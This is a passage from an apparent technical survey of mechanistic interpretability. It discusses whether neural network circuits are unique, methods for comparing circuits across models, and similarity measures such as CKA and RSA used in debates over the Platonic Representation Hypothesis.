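They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. An assignment is valid if translating a neuron's inputs into 0s and 1s and applying the gate gives the same answer as running the network and translating the neuron's value. This is the equation from the start of this section, with a logical formula in place of model B. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each. Part of this variety comes from the choice of cut-off between 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.25 and an AND gate with a cut-off of 0.75.

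Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with a formula for XOR and searching for neurons that hold its intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate result in the formula with its value from another input, made the same replacement in the network, and checked whether the outputs agreed. They tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect matches. Each formula had some of these matches, so the algorithm was not unique.

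The location of a given algorithm was not unique either. In another XOR network, they tested 56 formulas, and four fitted perfectly. One of the four was "A or B, but not both". Either of two neurons in the first hidden layer could serve as "A or B", so this algorithm had two possible locations.

Some of these rivals are hardly different, though. The four formulas form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in whether they record a result such as "A or B" or its negation, "neither A nor B". One pair differs from the other only by a redundant step, which combines the finished answer with "A or B" again without changing it. The raw counts therefore overstate how many substantially different algorithms fit a network, at least in this case.

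As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training the networks to a lower error made little difference.

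They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This shows that the problem also occurs with more realistic data, but those layers had only three neurons each, so the result gives little evidence about wide layers.

### Rival circuits in language models

A language model can have more than one circuit for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subnetworks that both solve the John-and-Mary task with perfect accuracy and overlap by only 4.1%.

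An exhaustive search is possible within a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually changed the model's answer to Simba, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

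Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The full group changed the answer in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's margin for the right answer was small, but in 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger margins after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative.

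A fairly mundane explanation is that the neurons' effects roughly add up, so when a model is close to changing its answer, many different combinations of neurons are enough to change it. These combinations could be overlapping samples of one mechanism that many neurons share, rather than rival mechanisms. The test counts them separately because it checks only whether each subset is sufficient.

### Stricter tests

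One response is that the usual tests are too lenient and better ones would eliminate most rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a simplicity criterion alone would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for using one more neuron. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to give a causal reason for anything it leaves out.

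Tests can also cover states that ordinary inputs don't produce. A single patch is enough to distinguish y = 2x₁ from y = x₁ + x₂. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits and prove that they remain faithful across continuous ranges of inputs and patched values. The vision models used in the experiments are standard in neural network verification research but far simpler than current language models.

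Proofs of this kind rule out circuits that work only on the tested inputs, but they can leave more than one circuit. Suppose a network outputs "yes" whenever either of two identical neurons is active. A circuit with only the first neuron reproduces this behaviour perfectly, and so does an equally small circuit with only the second. Both would fail a test that required the behaviour to disappear when the circuit is removed. Only a circuit with both neurons would pass, and it is larger than it needs to be to reproduce the behaviour. Researchers would still have to choose between these standards after matching the networks' states.

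Anyone who relies on stricter tests concedes this view's main point, that a translation learned from ordinary states is not enough to compare circuits, because the additional evidence comes from intervening in each model.

### Harder tasks

XOR may allow unusually many solutions because it is so easy. Harder tasks should have fewer, as contravariance theory predicts, and language models have to do many things at once. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this prediction. When they trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates in parallel, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but adding a fifth and a sixth made no clear difference.

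Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, using 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence by updating a running state at each step. In one of the four tasks, the network had to remember the last signal on each of several channels, and adding channels made the task harder. They trained 50 networks on each version of a task, starting each network from different random weights. They then compared how the networks' states changed over time, ignoring differences in rotation and reflection, and how similar their weights were, ignoring differences in the order of the neurons.

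On harder tasks, the networks' states evolved more similarly, but their weights were further apart. This is roughly what we would expect if the second view were right, since the weights are the connections that make up circuits.

The measured distance between weights may overstate how much the networks' connections differ. Huang and colleagues found that weights move further from their starting values on harder tasks, and larger weights would increase the distance even if the pattern of connections stayed the same. Their measure also treats two networks as different when one has only flipped the sign of a neuron and all its connections, which doesn't affect the output in these networks. Still, the experiment shows that networks' states can become more alike without their weights doing the same. Harder tasks are therefore a reason to expect models to converge on the course of a computation,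 but separate evidence is needed that they converge on the connections that carry it out.

Larger networks were more alike in both respects when Huang and colleagues held constant how strongly training reshaped the networks' features. This is compatible with the finding that larger networks have more explanations, because two large networks can closely resemble each other while each contains many circuits that pass the usual tests.

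### A coarser notion of the same circuit

Perhaps having many circuits doesn't matter if they all do the same thing. Méloux and colleagues point out that, for practical purposes, an explanation may only need to predict a model's behaviour or help people control it. Researchers could then count two circuits as the same if they are interchangeable.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides the best evidence for this approach. Makou, Niu and colleagues used an automated method to find 75 circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, the task that induction circuits perform, in five Pythia models. Some circuits came from prompts with rare words and others from prompts with common ones. Even when the words were equally common, two circuits from the same model shared only 39% to 80% of their combined connections, depending on the model.

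These differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared only in circuits for words of a particular frequency and added them to the core that all the circuits shared. Adding them improved performance on words of other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on words of the original frequency. They also ran the same tests on small transformers they had trained to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the difference. They conclude that the method was picking from a set of equivalent circuits each time.

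Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring result for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. Varying the search settings, using only options from published software, produced 7,561 circuits. A typical pair shared 4% of their connections. Agreement between circuits on which prompts they got right was also barely above chance, at 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

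Many of Mahale's circuits were poor, however. The smallest got only about half the prompts right, so there is little reason to expect them to share a mechanism. The largest got about 95% right, so their score depends on whether a few errors fall on the same prompts, which is a weak test of how the circuits work. Makou and colleagues kept their search settings fixed for each model, and all their circuits retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy, except those in the smallest model. Together, the two studies suggest that good circuits found by a consistent method can be interchangeable, but that researchers can't assume this of any two circuits for the same task.

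The coarser notion also has a drawback, which depends on how coarse it is. If identical outputs are enough, every network that computes XOR has the same circuit, and researchers learn nothing about the steps by comparing them. If the networks must also pass through matching states, a perfect index would be enough to tell whether their circuits match, but y = 2x₁ and y = x₁ + x₂ would count as the same circuit if x₁ and x₂ were always equal. A researcher who had studied one would then make wrong predictions about patching the other. Requiring the same response to patching would separate them, but researchers would then have to experiment on both models.

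Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits were interchangeable within a single model, where researchers can keep a connection found on one set of prompts while running the model on another. They cannot swap circuits directly between two models, because the second model has different parts. Instead, they would have to translate a state from one model into the other and check whether it has the same effect there. A shared index could supply the translation, but researchers would still need to run the experiment to find out whether the circuits match.

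## The view that circuits can be compared without a shared index

If researchers have to experiment on both models anyway, those experiments may be enough to compare the circuits. On this view, two circuits match if corresponding interventions have corresponding effects, so researchers don't first have to describe either model's states in universal coordinates. Direct comparison also assumes only that two models do something similar on one task, whereas a shared index works only if many models represent much the same things.

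Matching interventions across models is difficult because the heads and neurons of one model have no built-in counterparts in another. Researchers therefore need some way to decide which intervention in the second model to compare with a given intervention in the first.

### Interpretive equivalence

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid the need for a shared index by intervening in each model separately. They compare sets of implementations rather than single circuits because one algorithm can have many implementations. They call two algorithms interpretively equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. In their conference slides, they give the intuition that if two models use the same algorithm, suitable changes to one can make it look like the other.

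To make variants of a model, they alter parts that lie outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. For the John-and-Mary task, they run the model on a normal prompt but give each head outside the circuit the output it had when the two names were exchanged. They measure the distance between two variants by fitting linear maps between their states in both directions and taking the larger error. The comparison of models A and B then goes as follows:

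1. Draw two variants of A and two of B.
2. Check whether the first variant of A is at least as close to the other variant of A as it is to the first variant of B. If so, add 1 to a running total, s.
3. Make the same check starting from B.
4. After n rounds, calculate the congruity, 1 − |s/n − 1|.

With 100 rounds there are 200 checks. If the states don't indicate which model a variant came from, a model's own variant will be closer about half the time. Then s is about 100 and the congruity is 1 − |1 − 1| = 1. If a model's own variant is always closer, s is 200 and the congruity is 1 − |2 − 1| = 0.

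Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task where they knew the right answer. The network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand. Four sort the list and then check it, for instance by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate, and the other two look for duplicates without sorting. For each algorithm, they produced 100 transformers that followed it, with two to six layers and states of 32 to 2,048 numbers. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

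Sun and Toneva then tested the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, using ten variants of each model and 200 prompts. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A score of 0.13 would result if a model's own variant were closer in 187 of 200 checks. Congruity was higher than for other cross-family pairs between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium and between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small, and they could only guess why.

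These results agree with the earlier studies, but they don't show that the circuits caused the difference. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and in how they divide text into tokens, and either could make their states harder to map onto each other. A better test would use two models from one family with different circuits, or two from different families with the same circuit. The test with hand-written algorithms can't replace this one, because its variants were separately trained networks of many sizes, while the variants of a language model are altered copies of a single set of weights.

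The formula can also give a perfect congruity of 1 to two sets that are easy to tell apart. Suppose A's variants are nearly identical and B's are scattered widely around them. A's variants are then always closer to each other than to B's, which adds 1 to s in every round. But a variant of B is closer to A's cluster than to another variant of B, which adds nothing. After n rounds s equals n, so the congruity is 1. Reporting the two halves of the total separately would expose such cases.

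### What the variants add, and what they leave open

Making variants partly solves the problem of states that no input produces. In the earlier example of y = 2x₁ and y = x₁ + x₂, the two models' states match on every real input. But x₂ is outside the first model's circuit and inside the second's, so a researcher may alter it only when making variants of the first model. The two sets of variants will therefore differ, so the method may be able to tell the models apart.

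How much a match implies depends on how loosely one describes the algorithm. Leaving out several small error terms, Sun and Toneva prove that

difference between algorithms ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between the models' states

where κ₁ is the greatest distance between any two implementations of the first algorithm, and κ₂ is the same for the second. If the description is as loose as "output the name that appears only once", very different circuits fit it and κ is large. With κ₁ and κ₂ both at 5, even a perfect match between states guarantees only that the difference is at most 10.

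They also prove that if any level of description is allowed, two models with the same outputs always share the trivial interpretation in which the input goes in and the answer comes out. Researchers therefore have to choose a level, which in practice they do when they decide which parts of a model to alter.

A high congruity score does not show which algorithm a circuit uses or which parts carry it out. Someone who had already interpreted the circuit in Pythia-160M could infer from a high score that Pythia-2.8B uses the same algorithm, but would still have to find out which of the larger model's heads do which job.

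### Predicting where a circuit is

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) try to use a small model's circuit to predict where a large model's circuit is located, because searching for circuits in large models takes a lot of compute.

They begin with a score for every attention head and MLP layer in the small (source) model. The scores come from direct attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the task. A learned matrix W turns these into scores for the components of the large (target) model:

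target scores = source scores × W

Llama-3 1B has 528 components and Llama-3 3B has 700, so W has 528 × 700 = 369,600 entries. A sigmoid function maps each target score to a number m between 0 and 1, which acts as a soft mask. Suppose two source heads have scores of 2 and 0.5, and W connects them to a target head with weights 1.5 and −2. The target head's score is 2×1.5 + 0.5×(−2) = 2, so m is about 0.88.

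To train W, Shao and colleagues run the target model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that removes the information the task depends on. They then mix the two runs at every component:

mixed state = m × normal state + (1 − m) × corrupted state

The head in the example keeps 88% of its normal state. Training minimises

KL(normal output ‖ mixed output) + λ × average m

The first term measures how far the mixed run's predictions are from the normal ones. The second penalises large masks, since otherwise W could keep the whole model. No one has to find the target circuit in advance, because the target model's behaviour under intervention provides the training signal.

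To evaluate the predictions, they ranked the target's components by predicted score, kept a growing share of them, and averaged the faithfulness over all circuit sizes. The six tasks were the John-and-Mary task, addition, subtraction and three sets of multiple-choice questions. In the hardest setting, "zero-shot" transfer, they trained W on the other tasks and tested it on one left out of training.

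From Llama-3 1B to 3B, zero-shot transfer averaged 0.44, compared with 0.25 for a random matrix and 0.38 for direct attribution on the 3B model itself. Transfer's advantage over direct attribution came entirely from the John-and-Mary task, addition and subtraction, where direct attribution found almost nothing. Direct attribution scored 0.28, 0.26 and 0.25 on these tasks, while transfer scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.49. On the three multiple-choice sets, where direct attribution worked, it averaged 0.49 and transfer averaged 0.44.

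Shao and colleagues suggest that attribution gives cleaner results on smaller models. Their averages for Llama-3 don't fit this well, since direct attribution scored 0.31 on the 1B model, 0.38 on the 3B and 0.73 on the 8B. W may instead do better because they train it on actual interventions in the target model, whereas attribution only estimates the effects of interventions. When they trained W to reproduce the target's attribution scores, zero-shot transfer fell to 0.31.

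The controls show that W learns something about which components correspond. Shuffling its columns, which sends each prediction to the wrong target component, reduced the scores to between 0.25 and 0.30. A fixed rule that paired layers by relative depth scored 0.25 on every task. Shuffling the source scores did less damage on some tasks. On the easier set of science questions, it still gave a score of 0.40, compared with 0.47 for zero-shot transfer. Part of what W learns there must be a general list of components that tend to be useful in the target model, regardless of the source model's circuit.

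Transfer was weaker for most other pairs. The table gives averages over the tasks, excluding addition for Qwen-2.5, which has no results for that task.

| Source and target | Random matrix | Direct attribution | Zero-shot transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
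| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 small to large | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 medium to large | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

On Qwen-2.5, where direct attribution works very well, transfer barely beats a random matrix. The two models in each pair also come from the same family, with nearly the same design and similar training. The results therefore give no direct evidence about transfer between families, let alone between a transformer and a state space model.

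A failed transfer doesn't mean that the circuits differ. Earlier researchers found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium share a circuit for the John-and-Mary task, and Sun and Toneva's method also grouped the two models together. Yet zero-shot transfer from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium scored 0.25, the same as a random matrix, while direct attribution in GPT-2 medium scored 1.42 (a circuit can outperform the full model).

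A successful transfer shows only which components matter. W might link a name-mover head in one model to an S-inhibition head in the other and still predict just as well, as long as both heads were important. The method also scores components but not the connections between them, so it doesn't show how the components work together.

### Swapping states between models

Researchers can test whether parts of two models do the same job by moving a state from one model into the other and checking whether it has the same effect there. *Model Alignment Search*, by Satchel Grant, uses this method, which extends a technique for single networks from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). In that technique, researchers write down an algorithm with a named variable, such as a count. They then train a rotation that gathers this variable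 into a few coordinates of the network's state, so that swapping those coordinates between two inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

Grant trains one rotation for each model, Q_A and Q_B, with a scaling factor. Both rotate their model's states into a common space, in which the first few coordinates should contain whatever the two models share and the rest contain everything else. To move information from A to B, Grant replaces B's shared coordinates with A's and rotates the result back:

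h_new = Q_B⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A]

D keeps the shared coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I − D does the reverse. Suppose the models must count objects and then produce that many response tokens. A's input contains five objects, and its rotated state is (5, 0.3). B's input contains two, and its rotated state is (2, −1). If only the first coordinate is shared, the swap gives B the state (5, −1). The transfer succeeds if B now produces five response tokens.

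Training covers swaps in both directions and swaps between two inputs to the same model, which encourages the rotations to keep irrelevant information out of the shared coordinates. The score is the lowest accuracy in any direction. This makes the test stricter than model stitching, an older method that trains a map from A's states to B's and replaces B's whole state with the result. Stitching can use parts of A's state that A never uses, and it needs to find only one workable state in B for each output.

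Grant tested the method mainly on small networks trained to count. Transfer worked well between two gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, when they differed only in seed. As few as four shared coordinates out of 128 were enough. Transfer between a GRU and a two-layer transformer worked poorly, although two standard measures of similarity between states gave high scores. Earlier work had explained the difference. The GRU keeps a running count, while the transformer recomputes the count from the preceding tokens at every step, so replacing its state at one position doesn't change its answer.

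This is good evidence that interventions can detect a difference in procedure that similarity scores miss. But the low score didn't show what the difference was, and it would have been hard to interpret without the earlier work, because the information might have been at another layer or the training of the rotations might have failed.

Even a successful swap shows only that later parts of B can use A's count, not that the two models computed the count in the same way. One might add 1 for each object while the other adds up pairs, and their counts could still be interchangeable. To compare whole circuits, researchers would have to swap states at several points and check each step between them.

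Grant fine-tuned copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest in the study, to produce either toxic or harmless text. States transferred better between two toxic copies than between a toxic and a harmless one. All the copies had the same architecture, so this experiment doesn't test whether the method works across different architectures.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tried a related experiment with transformers from different families. For each pair of models, a small network learned to translate the middle-layer state for a question from one model into the other. In three pairs, the translated state was closer to the correct state than to any of 19 others 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. In a fourth pair, from Qwen2-0.5B to FLAN-T5, whose encoder attends to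 later tokens as well as earlier ones, the rate was 5%. Cárdenas Piepereit left that pair out of the next test, which inserted translated states into the second model and checked whether the text it generated reflected the original question. This worked in 23.3% of trials from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, and in none when the inserted state came from a wrong question. It never worked in the two pairs that had Mistral-7B as the target.

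The one success is tentative because each pair had only 30 trials. The failures are also ambiguous, because Mistral might not respond even to its own states when they are inserted this way. Still, the three pairs in the insertion test looked about equally good judged by their states alone, and only the intervention revealed a difference between them.

### Pairwise maps and common spaces

None of these methods requires universal named axes, but each has to relate the two models, in effect by building a small, temporary index for that pair. Sun and Toneva fit new linear maps for every comparison and then discard them. Shao and colleagues keep their matrix and reuse it for other tasks. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes maps in both directions between two models, which let researchers apply one model's probes (small classifiers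 that read a property from a state) to the other.

For two models, mapping one directly to the other is less work than building a universal index, but the number of pairs grows quickly. n models form n(n−1)/2 pairs, while a common space needs only n maps, one for each model. With 100 models, there are 4,950 pairs, and adding another model creates 100 more but requires only one new map to a common space. Matrices like W work in only one direction, so covering both directions doubles the pairwise count to n(n−1), or 9,900 for 100 models.

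Model Alignment Search trains one rotation per model rather than one map per pair of models. The standard training procedure still averages over every combination of source and target, so this saves less computation than it appears to. For 100 models there are 10,000 combinations, though researchers could train on a sample of them. More importantly, Grant compared only two models at a time, and notes that adding more could make the alignment either better or worse.

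Another way to avoid comparing every pair of models is to map them all to one reference model. Sun and Toneva prove that their distance measure obeys the triangle inequality, so if two models' states are each within 0.1 of the reference, they are within 0.2 of each other. If both are 0.9 away, they could be anywhere from identical to 1.8 apart, and someone would have to compare them directly. The reference model also acts as an index whose axes are its own states, so the index omits anything that model doesn't represent.

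The common space in Model Alignment Search is close to an index but has no fixed axes. Rotating every model's shared coordinates in the same way doesn't change the results of any swap, so a single coordinate has no meaning of its own. Researchers can label a group of coordinates by training them to carry a particular variable, such as the count, but they have to know which variable to look for.

Each of these spaces also covers only one task. For ten models and 20 tasks, researchers would need 200 rotations, or 900 pairwise comparisons if they used congruity. An index that covered every task would need only ten maps, if the models' states agree closely enough for the same maps to work for every task.

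## Do the internal states of different models agree?

An index that covers every task needs models whose states agree over a wide range of inputs. Models have no common axes, so researchers test agreement by giving two models the same inputs and comparing the relative distances between the resulting states in each model. The two models partly agree if, for example, both place a sentence about cats closer to one about dogs than to one about tax law.

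### Three scores that need no matching axes

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain regions, individuals, species and computational models. Comparing their activity directly would require a map from the neurons of one system to the units of the other. *Representational geometry*, an article on the method, points out that comparing tables of distances removes this need. Each table has a row and a column for every input, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* explains, and each entry measures how much the states for two inputs differ. If D_X(i, j) is the distance between model X's states for inputs i and j, the score is

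RSA = rank correlation of D_X(i, j) with D_Y(i, j), over all pairs of inputs

With 1,024 inputs there are 523,776 pairs. A rank correlation depends only on how each model orders these pairs from closest to farthest. Rotating a model's states, doubling them all, or squaring every distance doesn't change the correlation.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead of distances. After subtracting each model's average state, let K(i, j) be the inner product of the first model's states for inputs i and j, and L(i, j) the same for the second model. The most common version, linear CKA, is

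CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

where the sums run over all i and j. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

Rotating the states or scaling them uniformly doesn't change CKA, but stretching them in one direction does. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, chose this property deliberately. They prove that a score unaffected by any reversible linear map is useless when the states have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. With 500 inputs and states of 768 numbers, for example, a linear map can turn almost any arrangement of the inputs into almost any other, so all models get the same score. They also argue that scale matters, because gradient descent is sensitive to it and networks trained from different seeds have similar large directions of variation.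 In their tests, CKA could identify corresponding layers in networks with different seeds and widths, where earlier scores failed.

The nearest-neighbour score is the one that Huh and colleagues used for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in model X, and n is the number of inputs, then

mutual nearest neighbours = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

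This score stays the same as long as the neighbours do, however much the distances change. It can therefore detect agreement between models that spread their inputs out very differently, but it does not measure how inputs relate beyond the k nearest neighbours.

### Why a score needs a chance baseline

Suppose each model's state is a single number. For three inputs, the first model's states are (−1, 0, 1) and the second's are (−1, −1, 2). Both lists already average zero. For states of one number, CKA is simply the squared correlation:

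CKA = (1 + 0 + 2)² / (2 × 6) = 9/12 = 0.75

The score of 0.75 is no evidence that these two models agree, even though it looks high, because two thirds of random pairings score the same. If the second model's states are shuffled among the inputs, there are six possible orderings. In four of them the 2 comes first or last, and CKA is still 0.75. In the other two the 2 is in the middle, and CKA is 0. The average is (4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0)/6 = 0.5.

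RSA behaves differently on the same states. The distances are (1, 2, 1) in the first model and (0, 3, 3) in the second, and their rank correlation is 0.5. Over the six orderings, the correlation is 0.5 four times and −1 twice, so it averages 0. The average is 0 for any two sets of states, but a score above 0 can still easily arise by chance, as it does here in four of the six orderings.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a general formula for the average CKA after shuffling:

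average CKA = √(P_X × P_Y) / (n − 1)

P is the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions in which a model's states vary. In the example, both models have P = 1, so the formula gives 1/2. If each model's states vary equally in 100 directions, the average with 1,024 inputs is 100/1,023, or about 0.1. With 500 directions, the average is about 0.49.

| Score | What it compares | What it ignores | Average after shuffling |
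|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Order of all pairwise distances | Rotation, uniform scaling and anything else that preserves the order | 0 |
| Linear CKA | Inner products of centred states | Rotation and uniform scaling | Rises with the number of directions in use, relative to the number of inputs |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which k inputs are closest | Anything that preserves the neighbours | k/(n − 1) |

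With ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, the nearest-neighbour score expected by chance is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. The highest score Huh and colleagues found between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, about 16 times the chance level for a single pair of layers.

### Correcting for width and depth

Larger models tend to have wider states and more layers. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that both can raise similarity scores without any real increase in agreement.

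Width matters because random states in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. The inner product of each input's state with itself is then much larger than its inner products with the others. CKA compares two tables of these inner products, and the diagonal entries dominate both. Such tables resemble each other whatever the models represent, which also inflates the scores of models that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple case where the true CKA is 0.25, the measured value approaches 1 as the states get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed. Kornblith and colleagues' finding that wider networks learn more similar states therefore needs a chance baseline.

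Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often score every pair and report the highest result. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. When Gröger and colleagues generated unrelated random states for imaginary models, the highest CKA score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

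Their correction, called calibration, repeats the whole measurement on shuffled data:

1. Score every pair of layers and take the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order at every layer, and take the highest score again. Repeat this several hundred times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below the threshold.

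A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In the three-input example above, the threshold is 0.75, so the calibrated score is 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. As in the original study, the inputs were 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They calculated how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. A high correlation means that better language models align more closely with vision models.

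| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA corrected for its average chance level | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the apparent global convergence largely disappears after calibration, while the convergence of neighbourhoods survives. For linear CKA, the correlation is weaker but still 0.45. Calibration weakened the evidence that global agreement grows as models improve, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and nearest neighbours.

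After calibration, the models still agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how close those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues tested this with a version of CKA that counts only inputs very close to each other and is sensitive to their exact distances. Its raw values were near 1 but fell to about 0 after calibration. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

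### Shared relations and exact distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and depend only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical values. If the trend disappears under CKA, either difference could be the reason.

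To separate the two, they needed a global score that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, directly or through one another. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. They then made a stricter version of both this score and the nearest-neighbour score, in which a shared link counts for less if the models disagree about its length:

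weight = exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

Here d_X and d_Y are the two lengths, each divided by a typical large distance in its model. A smaller τ now makes the test stricter by penalising the same mismatch more.

On the same 204 pairs and 1,024 captioned images, all pairs agreed significantly on both neighbours and trees after calibration. Both scores generally rose with model size, and their correlation across pairs was 0.968. Requiring the distances to match as well reduced both scores by similar amounts. The table shows how much of each calibrated score remained, along with the weight of a link whose length differs by 10%.

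| τ | Weight of a 10% mismatch | Nearest neighbours, share remaining | Spanning tree, share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a smaller τ reduces the weight of every imperfect match. You and colleagues therefore checked whether larger language models still scored higher than smaller ones in the same family, since a uniform decline would not change that order. For neighbours, the average rank correlation between size and score fell from 0.91 with no distance requirement to 0.29 at the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001. For trees, it fell from 0.77 to 0.13. At the strictest setting, 89.7% of pairs still agreed significantly on neighbours, but only 40.2% agreed on trees. A further 143 pairs of video and language models showed a similar pattern.

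However, the distances are not very different. Ignoring calibration, a mismatch of about 10% on every shared link would produce roughly the 39% that remained at τ = 0.1. Whether that counts as weak agreement depends on the purpose. The nearest-neighbour test is also fairly undemanding, since it only compares distances that are already small in both models.

The claim about global structure has a more serious weakness. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. If such a link were missing, adding it would create a loop, and removing a longer link from that loop would shorten the tree. At least half of the links in every tree therefore join an input to its nearest neighbour.

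Shi and colleagues compared the trees of 136 pairs of vision and language models, using 2,047 inputs. Nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees had in common, so the tree score mostly duplicates a local score. The remaining links connect separate clusters and carry global information. Models agreed on these links more than expected by chance in 93% of pairs at middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer, but they could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

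### Whether calibration removes too much

Shi and colleagues also dispute the loss of the CKA trend, objecting to how the highest score over many layers is calibrated. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.05, while another pair, with states that vary in more directions, has a CKA of 0.35 and a chance level of 0.30. The highest real score is 0.40, from the first pair, but the highest score after shuffling is about 0.30, from the second. Calibration gives (0.40 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.14, although the first pair calibrated alone would get (0.40 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.37. If the highest chance level grows faster than the real score as models get larger, an upward trend can vanish or reverse.

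They found this in three of four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA with a set of vision models.

| Family | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

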